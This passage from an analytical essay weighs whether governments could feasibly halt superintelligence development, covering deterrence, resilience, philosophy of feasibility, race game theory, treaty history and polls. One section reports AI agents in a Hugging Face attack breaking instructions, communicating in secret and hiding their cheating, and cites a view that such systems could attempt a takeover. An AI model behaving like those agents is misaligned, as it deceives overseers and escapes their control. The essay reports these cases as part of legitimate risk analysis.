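Outside evaluators should shorten such delays, and Anthropic has made progress here. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, in October the company gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Even with good access, the evidence can be hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but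 found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The threshold doesn't give much warning if the company and its evaluators can't be sure whether a model has crossed it.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest relying instead on the mutual threats of sabotage that Barnett and Scher examined, where each country holds back for fear that its rivals would wreck its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the major powers are already in this position.

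They also reject a voluntary moratorium as politically unrealistic. They argue that armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger a pause, and that without verification or a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Deterrence seems to avoid this difficulty, since a government can threaten sabotage without anyone else's agreement.

If deterrence worked perfectly, no country would race to superintelligence, which would remove much of the same risk as a halt. Deterrence could also start at once. Its main weakness is that a government would have to judge when to strike, and be sure enough of that judgement to risk a war. METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, with the company's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still reported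 significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence. Foreign spies would usually have much less evidence.

Hendrycks and his colleagues propose making deterrence more stable by clarifying which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. These precautions are sensible, but like a halt, they require governments to agree on limits and accept some form of inspection. MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage and military action as a last resort against a country that refuses to stop, so both proposals rely to some extent on the threat of force. Deterrence could help enforce a halt. As a substitute for one, it would spare governments from signing a treaty but leave them with many of the same technical problems and a greater chance of attacking each other by mistake.

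It also does little about a danger that governments share. If Washington and Beijing let their companies advance at about the same speed, each might see no bid for dominance by the other, and both could still lose control of AI.

### A lead for the democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to stay ahead in AI. They would secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and deny or delay rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would then use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for joining. Amodei hoped the coalition would eventually become so strong and attractive that its remaining opponents would give up competing.

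The US already restricts chip exports to China, and voters don't have to fear extinction to want their country ahead. This gives the plan a large political advantage over a halt. But the plan mainly reduces the risk that a dictatorship will control the most powerful AI. It would reduce the risk of nobody controlling that AI only if the coalition used its lead to slow down.

Amodei's later essays accept this, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But ChinaTalk estimates the present lead at little more than half a year, so the democracies would have to extend it before they could use a year or two of it. Officials might never think the lead long enough, as Qian found in Washington. Companies have a similar reason to put off slowing down. Calvin's list of complaints includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and its deals for $500 billion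 of computing power. Both fit a company that intends to use a lead for safety, but they would look much the same if it never used the lead that way.

Using the lead to slow down would also take an agreement. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would pass it, so the companies in the coalition would need shared limits and somebody to check them. A government could impose those limits by law, which is easier than getting China to agree. But the slowdown would end when China caught up, unless China had agreed to slow down as well. Amodei's September 2026 proposal ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones for much the same reason. A lead might be a good way to begin a managed slowdown, and it might persuade China to bargain. China might equally race harder against a coalition that had said it intended to dominate.

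People could tell fairly easily if the lead were shrinking by comparing American and Chinese models, but they would find it much harder to notice that the leading democracy's own AI was misaligned.

### Resilience, from people who doubt the danger

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about AI, so they don't offer their alternative as a way to stop superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but businesses and public bodies take decades to reorganise around them, which gives people time to adapt. They expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as monitoring, auditing, fail-safes and limits on what a system may do.

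Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. Companies would report incidents, governments would hire technical experts, and defenders would strengthen the systems that attackers target. Email services, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose broad restrictions on who may develop AI because they fear that such rules would concentrate power in a few organisations, so that a single failure could do more damage.

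*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in the *Breakthrough Journal*, takes a similar view. Its two writers have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe and claim no special expertise in AI. They think new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, so the necessary measures are "less sweeping" than either the pessimists or their critics suppose. They accept that the AI agents in the Hugging Face attack broke instructions, communicated in secret and hid their cheating. But they see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and they regard AI mainly as a powerful tool that governments, criminals and others can misuse.

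Software can do terrible damage without a will of its own, as the essay says, so whether the agents had one matters less than this argument suggests. Christiano draws a very different lesson from the same attack. He thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or want full control. He believes an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year.

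Resilience does well on several of the tests. Governments and companies can adopt it one step at a time, it needs no treaty, and a law that requires companies to report incidents makes failures easier to notice. It would be worth having even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about superintelligence, because better-defended computer systems and laboratories would give a hostile AI fewer ways to do harm. By Greenblatt's sums, this could justify a lot of work on resilience, because if it were sure to lower the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points, it would be worth more than a campaign that made an agreement 5 percentage points more likely.

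Resilience works by letting people recover from harm and learn from it, so it can replace a halt only if the worst failures leave somebody able to recover and learn. Narayanan and Kapoor think somebody will be. If they are right, the case for a halt fails at its first premise, that the risk is unacceptable without some measure, and the political difficulty of a halt hardly matters. They would oppose a halt even if every government were ready to sign. Someone who thinks they are probably right, but still sees a 10% chance that superintelligence would escape control for good, can't rely on resilience as they do.

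## Whether unwillingness counts as inability

Supporters of a halt say it is difficult but not impossible. Opponents often answer that governments will never agree to one. Both could be right, because a government that refuses to stop its AI companies may still be able to stop them. Philosophers disagree about when such a refusal counts as an inability. Their answers affect whether "it will never happen" is a reason to drop a proposal or just a complaint about the people in charge.

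### What "ought implies can" rules out

The usual starting point is the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. A surgeon in London has no duty to operate this minute on a patient in Sydney. If a halt were impossible in that way, no government would have a duty to bring one about, however much good it would do, and opponents could reject it without offering an alternative.

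The principle also affects what people ought to do instead. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) describe someone who carelessly misses the only flight that would get them to a friend's wedding in time. That person no longer has a duty to attend, but ought to call and apologise.

How much the principle excludes depends on what "can" means. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish two senses of feasibility. In the binary sense, an outcome is feasible for someone unless a hard constraint, such as logic or physics, rules it out. In the comparative sense, one outcome is more feasible than another if somebody's actions are more likely to bring it about, given soft constraints such as the economy, political institutions and culture. Soft constraints make success less likely, but people can often change them.

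Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, expresses both senses as probabilities. If P(O | A) is the chance of outcome O when somebody takes action A, then:

- O is feasible in the binary sense if somebody has an available action for which P(O | A) is above zero.
- O's degree of feasibility is P(O | A) for whichever available action gives O the best chance.

A halt passes the binary test, since no law of nature stops two governments from switching off their data centres. Some hard constraints are temporary. A person who speaks only English can't give a speech in Portuguese today but can sign up for lessons, and governments can't yet use monitoring devices that nobody has built. But almost every serious proposal passes the binary test, so Lawford-Smith thinks it is of little use in politics. She prefers to ask how feasible an outcome is and weigh that against how good it would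 be. Only an outcome with no chance at all is ruled out regardless of how good it would be.

In *Political Feasibility is Political*, Spiekermann argues that "ought implies can" properly applies to a particular person at a particular time. Politics is about groups that change over years or generations, so what they can't do today doesn't normally limit what they can achieve later. That makes the principle a poor objection to a treaty that might take five years to negotiate. It would be a better objection if superintelligence were only two years away, because governments would then have to act by a particular date.

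### The lazy father and the chicken dance

An action can be very unlikely and still be feasible. Brennan and Southwood describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter's hockey game, though nothing prevents him from going. They therefore propose that an action is feasible for someone who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. By this test, it is feasible for the father to attend the game, but not for someone with no medical training to perform brain surgery.

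The philosopher David Estlund makes the same point with an example quoted in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025). It is "pretty easy to dance like a chicken in front of your boss", though hardly anybody will. Estlund thinks the same is true of some things that morality requires. If being unlikely to do something cancelled the duty to do it, people could escape their duties by being stubborn. A president's refusal to consider a halt therefore doesn't prove that a halt is impossible.

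Lawford-Smith argues that effort doesn't reduce feasibility either. In her example, a man has enough time and money to stage his wife's favourite opera, so he can do it, even though it would take all he has. Doubling your money by betting it all on black at a casino takes no effort, but the chance of success is slightly less than even. By this standard, the cures and profits that a halt would delay are reasons against a halt, but they don't make it less feasible.

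On Brennan and Southwood's account, opponents would have to show that a halt would probably fail even if the relevant governments sincerely tried. They could cite hidden data centres and better algorithms as evidence, but not a government's lack of interest in trying.

### People who can't bring themselves to try

This account has trouble with people who are psychologically unable to try. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood imagines that the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he can't try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. If he tried, he would easily succeed, so the account implies that the rescue is feasible for him. Many people think this implication is wrong, though some philosophers accept it.

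In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens treats motivation as a resource, like money, technology or working institutions. An outcome is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have or could develop from those they have. He objects that the success-if-tried account leaves out the limits of what people can bring themselves to do, and that these limits aren't always shameful. Decent leaders may hold back from a risky joint effort because they can't be sure others will do their part. He thinks the breakdown of economic cooperation between the world wars was such a case. A government that would gladly stop AI development if it trusted its rival to stop too is in much the same position.

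Wiens also cites a former Indian civil servant who said it wasn't feasible for India to do more about climate change than make voluntary cuts, because doing more would constrain economic growth. Wiens takes this as evidence of how people ordinarily use the word "feasible". But officials also have an obvious motive to describe a choice as a necessity, and Estlund's argument is aimed at that habit.

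Even Wiens excludes only what people find themselves incapable of choosing, so he doesn't treat every refusal as an inability. He also points out that people can invest some resources to gain others, for example by reforming institutions to handle the next collective problem better. Crisis hotlines and shared chip tracking might be such investments, because they would give Washington and Beijing some practice at relying on each other.

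The philosopher Zofia Stemplowska distinguishes the unwilling from the incapable by asking whether any conceivable incentive would make them try. A big enough bribe would get the lazy father to the hockey game, but no bribe would get the imaginary Phelps into the water. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, players acting as governments often agreed to a shutdown after an AI escaped. If real governments would do the same, they are unwilling today rather than incapable. But as Carey notes, the incentive doesn't have to be one that anybody can offer. The test can help decide whom to blame, but it gives a campaigner little idea of how to change a government's mind.

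In a later paper, *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood argues that people use the idea of feasibility to separate the things it makes sense to make a decision about from the things it doesn't. Nobody can sensibly decide to hit a bullseye a hundred times in a row while blindfolded, because success would be a fluke. Two parties also can't sensibly deliberate about a joint action if they disagree so deeply that they have no prospect of deciding anything together. He suggests that the United States and China may be in that position over the South China Sea.

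This is probably the best philosophical argument for calling a halt infeasible. Each government could stop its own companies, yet the two might be unable to decide jointly to stop. But the argument only works if their disagreement can't be resolved, and that isn't obvious, since they have already announced "joint guardrails" for AI, however vague.

People also sometimes call one thing infeasible when they are thinking of another. Southwood gives the example of someone who judges a carbon-neutral economy infeasible because a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices is infeasible. An opponent of a halt may likewise be thinking of one that preserves America's lead or keeps foreign inspectors out of its data centres. That kind of halt may well be infeasible, but this doesn't rule out a halt in which America gives up its lead and admits inspectors.

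### Professor Procrastinate and the treaty

Estlund denies that people ought to do only what they can bring themselves to will, so he is wary of letting facts about motivation limit political philosophy. Sirsch (2021) reports in *Beyond "Ought Implies Feasible"* that Southwood and Wiens object that his view conflicts with the principle that people ought to do only what is feasible. Sirsch accepts the principle but thinks it doesn't settle which limits on motivation should count, because different kinds of theory need different limits. For example, a theory of how humanity ought to treat superintelligence might ignore the stubbornness of today's leaders, but a plan for next year's campaign has to take it into account.

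Carey gives the example of activists who want to abolish capital punishment. Appeals to human dignity would persuade few voters, while complaints about the cost of executions would persuade many. The activists can blame voters for caring more about cost than dignity, but it would be irresponsible to plan the campaign as if appeals to dignity would work.

Advice becomes more puzzling when the person who won't act is the one asking for it. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person to write the review and could easily do it. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would let the editor find someone else.

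Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline, but also that he ought to accept and write the review. These judgements are compatible because the first is about accepting, given what he would do afterwards, and the second is about the whole course of action. Their view is called actualism because it considers what he would actually do. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best thing he can do and his laziness is no excuse.

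The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar case, in which a guest could behave well at an ex-partner's wedding but would get drunk and ruin it. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, also discuss securitism, the view that a person's obligations depend on what they can ensure by forming an intention now. On this view, Procrastinate should accept if a firm resolution today would get the review written, and decline if no resolution would last.

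A state that could keep a treaty but wouldn't may face the same kind of choice. The values here are invented:

| Professor Procrastinate | A state offered a treaty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | Signs and complies | 10 |
| Declines | Stays out | 6 |
| Accepts and never writes it | Signs and cheats | 0 |

If the state were certain to cheat, an actualist would advise it to stay out. If it had a probability *p* of complying, signing would be worth 10*p* on average, so it should sign only if *p* were above 60%.

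The advice changes if a broken treaty is better than none. If the state would comply for several years before cheating, and safety researchers would use those years well, signing and cheating might be worth 7. Signing would then be better even if the state were sure to cheat eventually.

A state can also make it harder for itself to cheat. Carey says that people who expect their resolve to weaken may have reason to make it harder to back out, and MIRI's draft treaty would do this by making a departing country hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Such rules also help with another difference between states and Procrastinate: the government that breaks a treaty is often not the one that signed it. A president who intends to comply can't promise that the next one will. Doubts about a successor are a more respectable reason for caution than Procrastinate's doubts about himself, because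 they concern somebody else's behaviour.

### Feasible for whom?

On Lawford-Smith's account, the circumstances in which a person acts include other people's motivation but not the person's own. For example, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave the country, and his refusal doesn't make doing so less feasible for him. But it does limit what is feasible for Australia, which can't easily take in North Korean immigrants if he won't let them out.

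She adds that a group can act only if it has some way of deciding together. A fruit-pickers' union could harvest a whole vineyard before the grapes went bad, but one picker or a crowd of strangers unwilling to cooperate couldn't. The American and Chinese governments are each organised like the union, but together they are closer to the strangers. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft would give them a way to make joint decisions, though they would have to agree to create it.

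A halt is at least partly a matter of choice for the two presidents together, although the American president would need money from Congress and the support of two-thirds of the Senate for a formal treaty. Either president alone faces a real obstacle if the other refuses, but can still make a serious offer. A single member of Congress can't bring about a halt, but can introduce a bill, hold hearings or vote to fund verification research.

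An advocate can only raise the odds of a halt, and Lawford-Smith's measure, the probability of an outcome given the agent's best action, can mislead here. If a halt has a 10% chance whatever the advocate does, the measure gives 10% even though the advocate makes no difference. The useful figure is how much the best action raises the probability compared with doing nothing. Geoffrey Brennan's *Feasibility in Optimizing Ethics* (2014) recommends judging the actions that the person receiving advice controls, and treating questions of feasibility as questions about what those actions would lead to. On this approach, the advocate's options are actions such as writing a briefing or organising a march, which are plainly feasible. The poor prospects of a halt count against the march only if they mean that marching would achieve too little.

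An outcome can also be feasible because somebody else could force it. Lawford-Smith imagines that Stephanie could make Jonathan run ten kilometres by threatening to spike his vegan meals with dairy. It is then feasible that he will run, whether or not he wants to. Similarly, a smaller country might join a halt under American and Chinese pressure even if its leaders never wanted one.

Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, argues that "feasible" has no single correct meaning, because people hold different facts fixed when they use it. Britain could adopt proportional representation without any change in human nature, but this looks much less feasible if the interests of the parties in Parliament are held fixed, since the current system gives the big parties most of the seats. Similarly, a lobbyist who holds the present Congress fixed and a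 historian who doesn't could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a halt is feasible.

### When the refusal is one's own

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner examined a similar problem in the debate about geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Some scientists argued that governments' failure to cut emissions was a reason to research geoengineering now. People in a future climate emergency could then choose it as a lesser evil than catastrophe.

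In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), Gardiner objected that this argument obscures where the emergency would come from. The generation that proposes the lesser evil is also the one refusing to cut emissions. Its refusal is presented as fixed, although it could still choose differently. Choosing the lesser evil doesn't excuse the people who made that choice necessary, and the argument draws attention away from other things they might owe later generations, such as compensation for the damage.

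His criticism shows why it matters who is calling the better option unrealistic, though it doesn't show that geoengineering would be wrong in an emergency. A company that says nobody will stop building more powerful AI, and concludes that it had better build the technology first, is partly predicting its own behaviour, unlike an independent analyst who makes the same prediction.

When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is mostly talking about other companies and authoritarian governments. Under Lawford-Smith's rule, he can count their unwillingness as an obstacle, but he cannot count Anthropic's, and he must take into account any influence Anthropic has on the others.

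Washington and Beijing could each truthfully say that the other won't stop, which limits what either can achieve alone. But someone advising both governments couldn't treat either refusal as an outside constraint, because the two governments could together end both refusals.

A person can also turn a refusal into a real inability by waiting. Brennan and Southwood discuss Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six o'clock but goes to a film at five, in a cinema 65 minutes away. At a quarter to six, it is useless to tell Adams to be on time, and he should phone Brown and apologise. Brennan and Southwood accept that he no longer has a duty to arrive at six, but they separate what he ought to do from how he ought to feel, and they think he ought to feel guilty.

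Southwood similarly suggests that an infeasible demand may be useless for deciding what to do but still fair as criticism. Carey thinks such criticism is fair only because the person could have acted differently earlier. Governments might delay until algorithms are so efficient that inspectors can no longer find a dangerous project. A halt would then be infeasible even for governments that wanted one, and campaigners would have to demand something else, but those governments could still be fairly criticized because they could have acted sooner.

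### Which difficulties can be a veto

A political difficulty can rule out a halt only if it would remain after the people responsible for it sincerely tried to overcome it. Even willing governments would fail if inspectors couldn't find projects large enough to build superintelligence, or if superintelligence arrived before any agreement could take effect. A disagreement that left Washington and Beijing unable to decide anything together would rule out a joint halt while it lasted, although each could still try to resolve the disagreement. Lack of authority can rule out particular actions for particular people. For example, a state legislator can't sign a treaty but can campaign for one.

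Hostile voters, industry lobbying, a reluctant Senate and ordinary distrust between rivals make a proposal less likely to be adopted, but they don't make adoption impossible. The odds may still be so low that an advocate should work on something else, depending on what the alternatives could achieve.

People may have a duty to try even when success is infeasible. Suppose a halt had only a 5% chance of working even if every major government backed it. That isn't "reasonably likely", so on Brennan and Southwood's account nobody would have a duty to achieve it. But as Carey notes, philosophers who think nobody is obliged to do the highly improbable can still accept that people are sometimes obliged to attempt it. A lifeguard with a one in twenty chance of reaching a drowning swimmer should usually get into the water, unless the attempt would endanger other swimmers.

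## How hard agreement is

Many people who call a halt infeasible assume that the United States and China would each keep racing whatever the other did. Whether they would depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is and how much it would mind the other winning. Simple game theory can show how these two judgements combine.

### Two countries that could both stop

Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries. One government thinks superintelligence would have a 50% chance of causing human extinction if its own country built it first and a 60% chance if the rival did, because it trusts its own engineers more. If neither country rushed, the risk would fall to 10%. If humanity survived, a country that had rushed and won would shape the world order. If neither had rushed, the order would lie somewhere between what the two countries wanted.

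Carlsmith doesn't put values on these outcomes, but doing so makes the choice easier to see. Let extinction be worth 0, your own country's order 1, the rival's order *v*, and a shared order (1 + *v*)/2. If both countries rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. On average, your country then gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.45(1 + *v*) | 0.4*v* |
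| You rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2*v* |

A government does better by rushing if its rival rushes, but if the rival holds back, it does better by holding back too, as long as 0.45(1 + *v*) is more than 0.5, which means *v* is above about 0.11. A government that thinks the rival's order would be worth more than a ninth of its own therefore has no reason to break a halt that the rival is keeping.

Above that value the game is a stag hunt, in which racing together and stopping together are both stable. Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer stopping together to racing together.

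The result depends heavily on the risks that a government believes in. With the same values for the outcomes, restraint becomes stable at very different points:

| Extinction risk if you rush alone | Extinction risk if neither rushes | *v* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | −0.89 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.89 |

A government that shared MIRI's fears would keep to a halt even if it thought living under its rival was worse than extinction, but a government that put the risk of rushing at 10% would keep to it only if it hardly cared who won.

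Even in a stag hunt, a government needs some trust in its rival. With Carlsmith's risk figures and a *v* of 0.5, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. At a *v* of 0.2, that threshold rises to 84%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that says its rival will obviously cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

Inspections can help where trust is missing if they might catch a cheat early enough for the other country to rejoin the race. At Carlsmith's risks, even a government with a *v* of 0 would stop wanting to cheat once the chance of being caught passed 20%. Inspectors need to be better when a government fears superintelligence less. If a government with a *v* of 0.5 puts the risks at 10% if it wins the race, 12% if its rival does and 5% if neither rushes, the chance of being caught would have to be above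 80%.

Neither trust nor inspections would help with a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, which Carlsmith expects to race regardless.

### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which each of two states chooses once, either to race or to pause. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on expert surveys. If it paused, it has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1.

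The state with the greater capability is more likely to win, but uncertainty about the technology, σ, makes its lead less decisive. Racing against a rival that has paused also improves a state's odds. Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, and let *P* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause:

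- if the rival pauses, when *C* is at least *W*(1 − *e*^−*B*)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1;
- if the rival races, when *C* is at least *sW*(*e*^*B* − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the outcome depends on how bad losing control is relative to how good winning safely is. If this ratio is below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above about 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

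On the scale of the previous example, 1.6 corresponds to a *v* of about 0.61, well above 0.11, because racing is much less dangerous in this model. Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A lead can make agreement harder. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. It would pause once *C* passed about 1.4, even if its rival were racing, but the rival would keep racing until *C* reached 3.6. If *C* were 2, the leader would pause and its rival would try to overtake it. This counts against the hope that a bigger American lead would bring about a halt, since China would have to fear superintelligence more before it agreed.

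The model probably understates what states would lose under a moratorium. In the model, when both states pause, one still ends up with safe superintelligence and neither loses anything by waiting, whereas a real halt might last decades. The model also leaves out verification, and Roussel and colleagues accept that a moratorium could be in every state's interest and still be infeasible. They add that a president facing an election may have reasons to act against the country's long-term interest.

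The paper concludes that a moratorium may be closer than people assume because governments increasingly worry about losing control. Its evidence includes opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. These are signs of real concern, but signing a declaration or founding an institute is far easier for a government than stopping its AI companies. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

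### What earlier agreements achieved

Supporters of a halt often point to treaties that worked. The campaign group behind PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and several others. A fairer list would include agreements that failed or only partly succeeded:

| Agreement | What it was meant to do | What happened |
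|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Put atomic energy under international control | The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | End nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their tests underground; France and China stayed out |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons | Nearly every country joined, but four more countries have the bomb |
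| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Every country joined, and emissions fell by more than 99% |
| New START, 2010 | Limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success, but its members had an easier task than governments trying to restrict superintelligence would. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Narrow AI systems might provide some of the benefits expected from superintelligence, such as help with designing drugs, but they wouldn't provide the military advantage that governments fear a rival will gain.

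The negotiators of the test ban wanted to end all testing, but they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. They banned the tests that other countries could detect from a distance and left underground tests out of the treaty. An AI agreement might easily end up the same way, limiting huge data centres but not research into better algorithms.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and there are nine today. But the treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI halt would demand the most from the countries furthest ahead, which would also have to enforce it.

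The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent in that respect, and it failed. The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once international inspection and control were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Each feared being the first to give something up. Washington and Beijing would face the same problem in deciding whose data centres to close first. But unlike in 1946, when only the United States had bombs to destroy, both countries have plenty of data centres and could close them simultaneously.

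#### What a list of successes leaves out

A list of successful treaties shows that rival governments sometimes agree to restrain themselves, but not how likely they are to do so, because ten successes could have come from 12 attempts or from 200. Governments are also more likely to sign treaties they find easy to obey, so a high rate of compliance may partly reflect who signed.

Agreements may not last either. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argued in Transformer that agreement on superintelligence is possible, citing a 1980s nuclear treaty and Britain's work on the landmine ban. He may mean the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States has since left. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine ban because they fear Russia.

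Pessimists also have a biased sample, because people remember the weapons governments built and seldom hear about the ones they gave up. States have started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Such cases suggest that restraint is more common than it looks, though governments often stopped because a project was too expensive or seemed unlikely to work. AI companies have less reason to give up, because they can sell their products at each step towards superintelligence.

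MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares an agreement to halt with military alliances between enemies who faced a greater danger, such as Churchill's with Stalin, or that of the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI prefers this to the comparison with non-proliferation because a halt would stop the superpowers as well as everyone else. It accepts that superintelligence is a less obvious threat than an invading army, but hopes the threat will become clear in time.

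The comparison explains well why rivals might suddenly cooperate, but it gives less reason to expect them to continue. None of the seven alliances MIRI lists lasted more than about ten years, and the Chinese civil war resumed after Japan's defeat. A halt might have to last for decades without a visible enemy, and its success might make the danger seem less frightening.

### Negotiating before the terms are settled

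Another objection is that nobody knows what an AI treaty should contain. The researcher David Manheim replies that countries can start negotiating before they settle the terms, as long as they largely share a goal and have some way to verify and enforce whatever they agree on. They can then work out which chips to track or where to set the limits during the talks, and change the rules later.

Manheim's main example is nuclear weapons. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and over several decades they signed separate treaties on testing, proliferation and the size of arsenals. He contrasts this with the pandemic treaty that countries began discussing in 2021. They agreed that they needed a treaty but had no common idea of what it should achieve, so the result contains few firm commitments.

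It is too early to say that China or America would never agree, because a government might reject a particular draft but accept something similar in return for concessions on trade or chips. Its real limits often become clear only during negotiations. Manheim doubts that proposals like MIRI's will determine what a real treaty contains.

This is a good answer to people who want every detail first. But it depends on a shared goal, and the United States and China haven't yet agreed that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe. Without that goal, AI talks could end up like the pandemic treaty. Agreement can also be slow. Seventeen years passed between the failed Baruch Plan and the first test ban. Manheim thinks the world was lucky that nuclear weapons developed slowly enough to allow for that delay, and he wants talks on AI to begin now.

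### What Americans tell pollsters

A president who wanted a halt would probably have some public support. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An October poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

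Support for stopping AI development varies a lot with the question. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause until AI was proved safe. In September 2026 Politico asked 2,064 adults whether to pause development to reduce the risks, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac offered four choices, including slowing down. The figures for its two faster options come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report on the poll.

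| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Immediate pause until proved safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Politico, in The Blaze | Pause; continue; don't know | 48%; 31%; 22% |
| Quinnipiac University | Stop until safety can be evaluated; slow down; same pace; faster | 30%; 47%; 14%; 5% |

When polls offer slowing down as an option, many people who might otherwise have backed a pause seem to prefer it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Even the 30% who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll chose to do so "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds more like a few months of testing than decades without more capable AI. The poll is clearer evidence of support for a managed slowdown than for a halt.

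#### Support and the price of a halt

People can support a measure in a poll without giving anything up, so the more useful surveys mention something voters would have to sacrifice, usually America's lead over China. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

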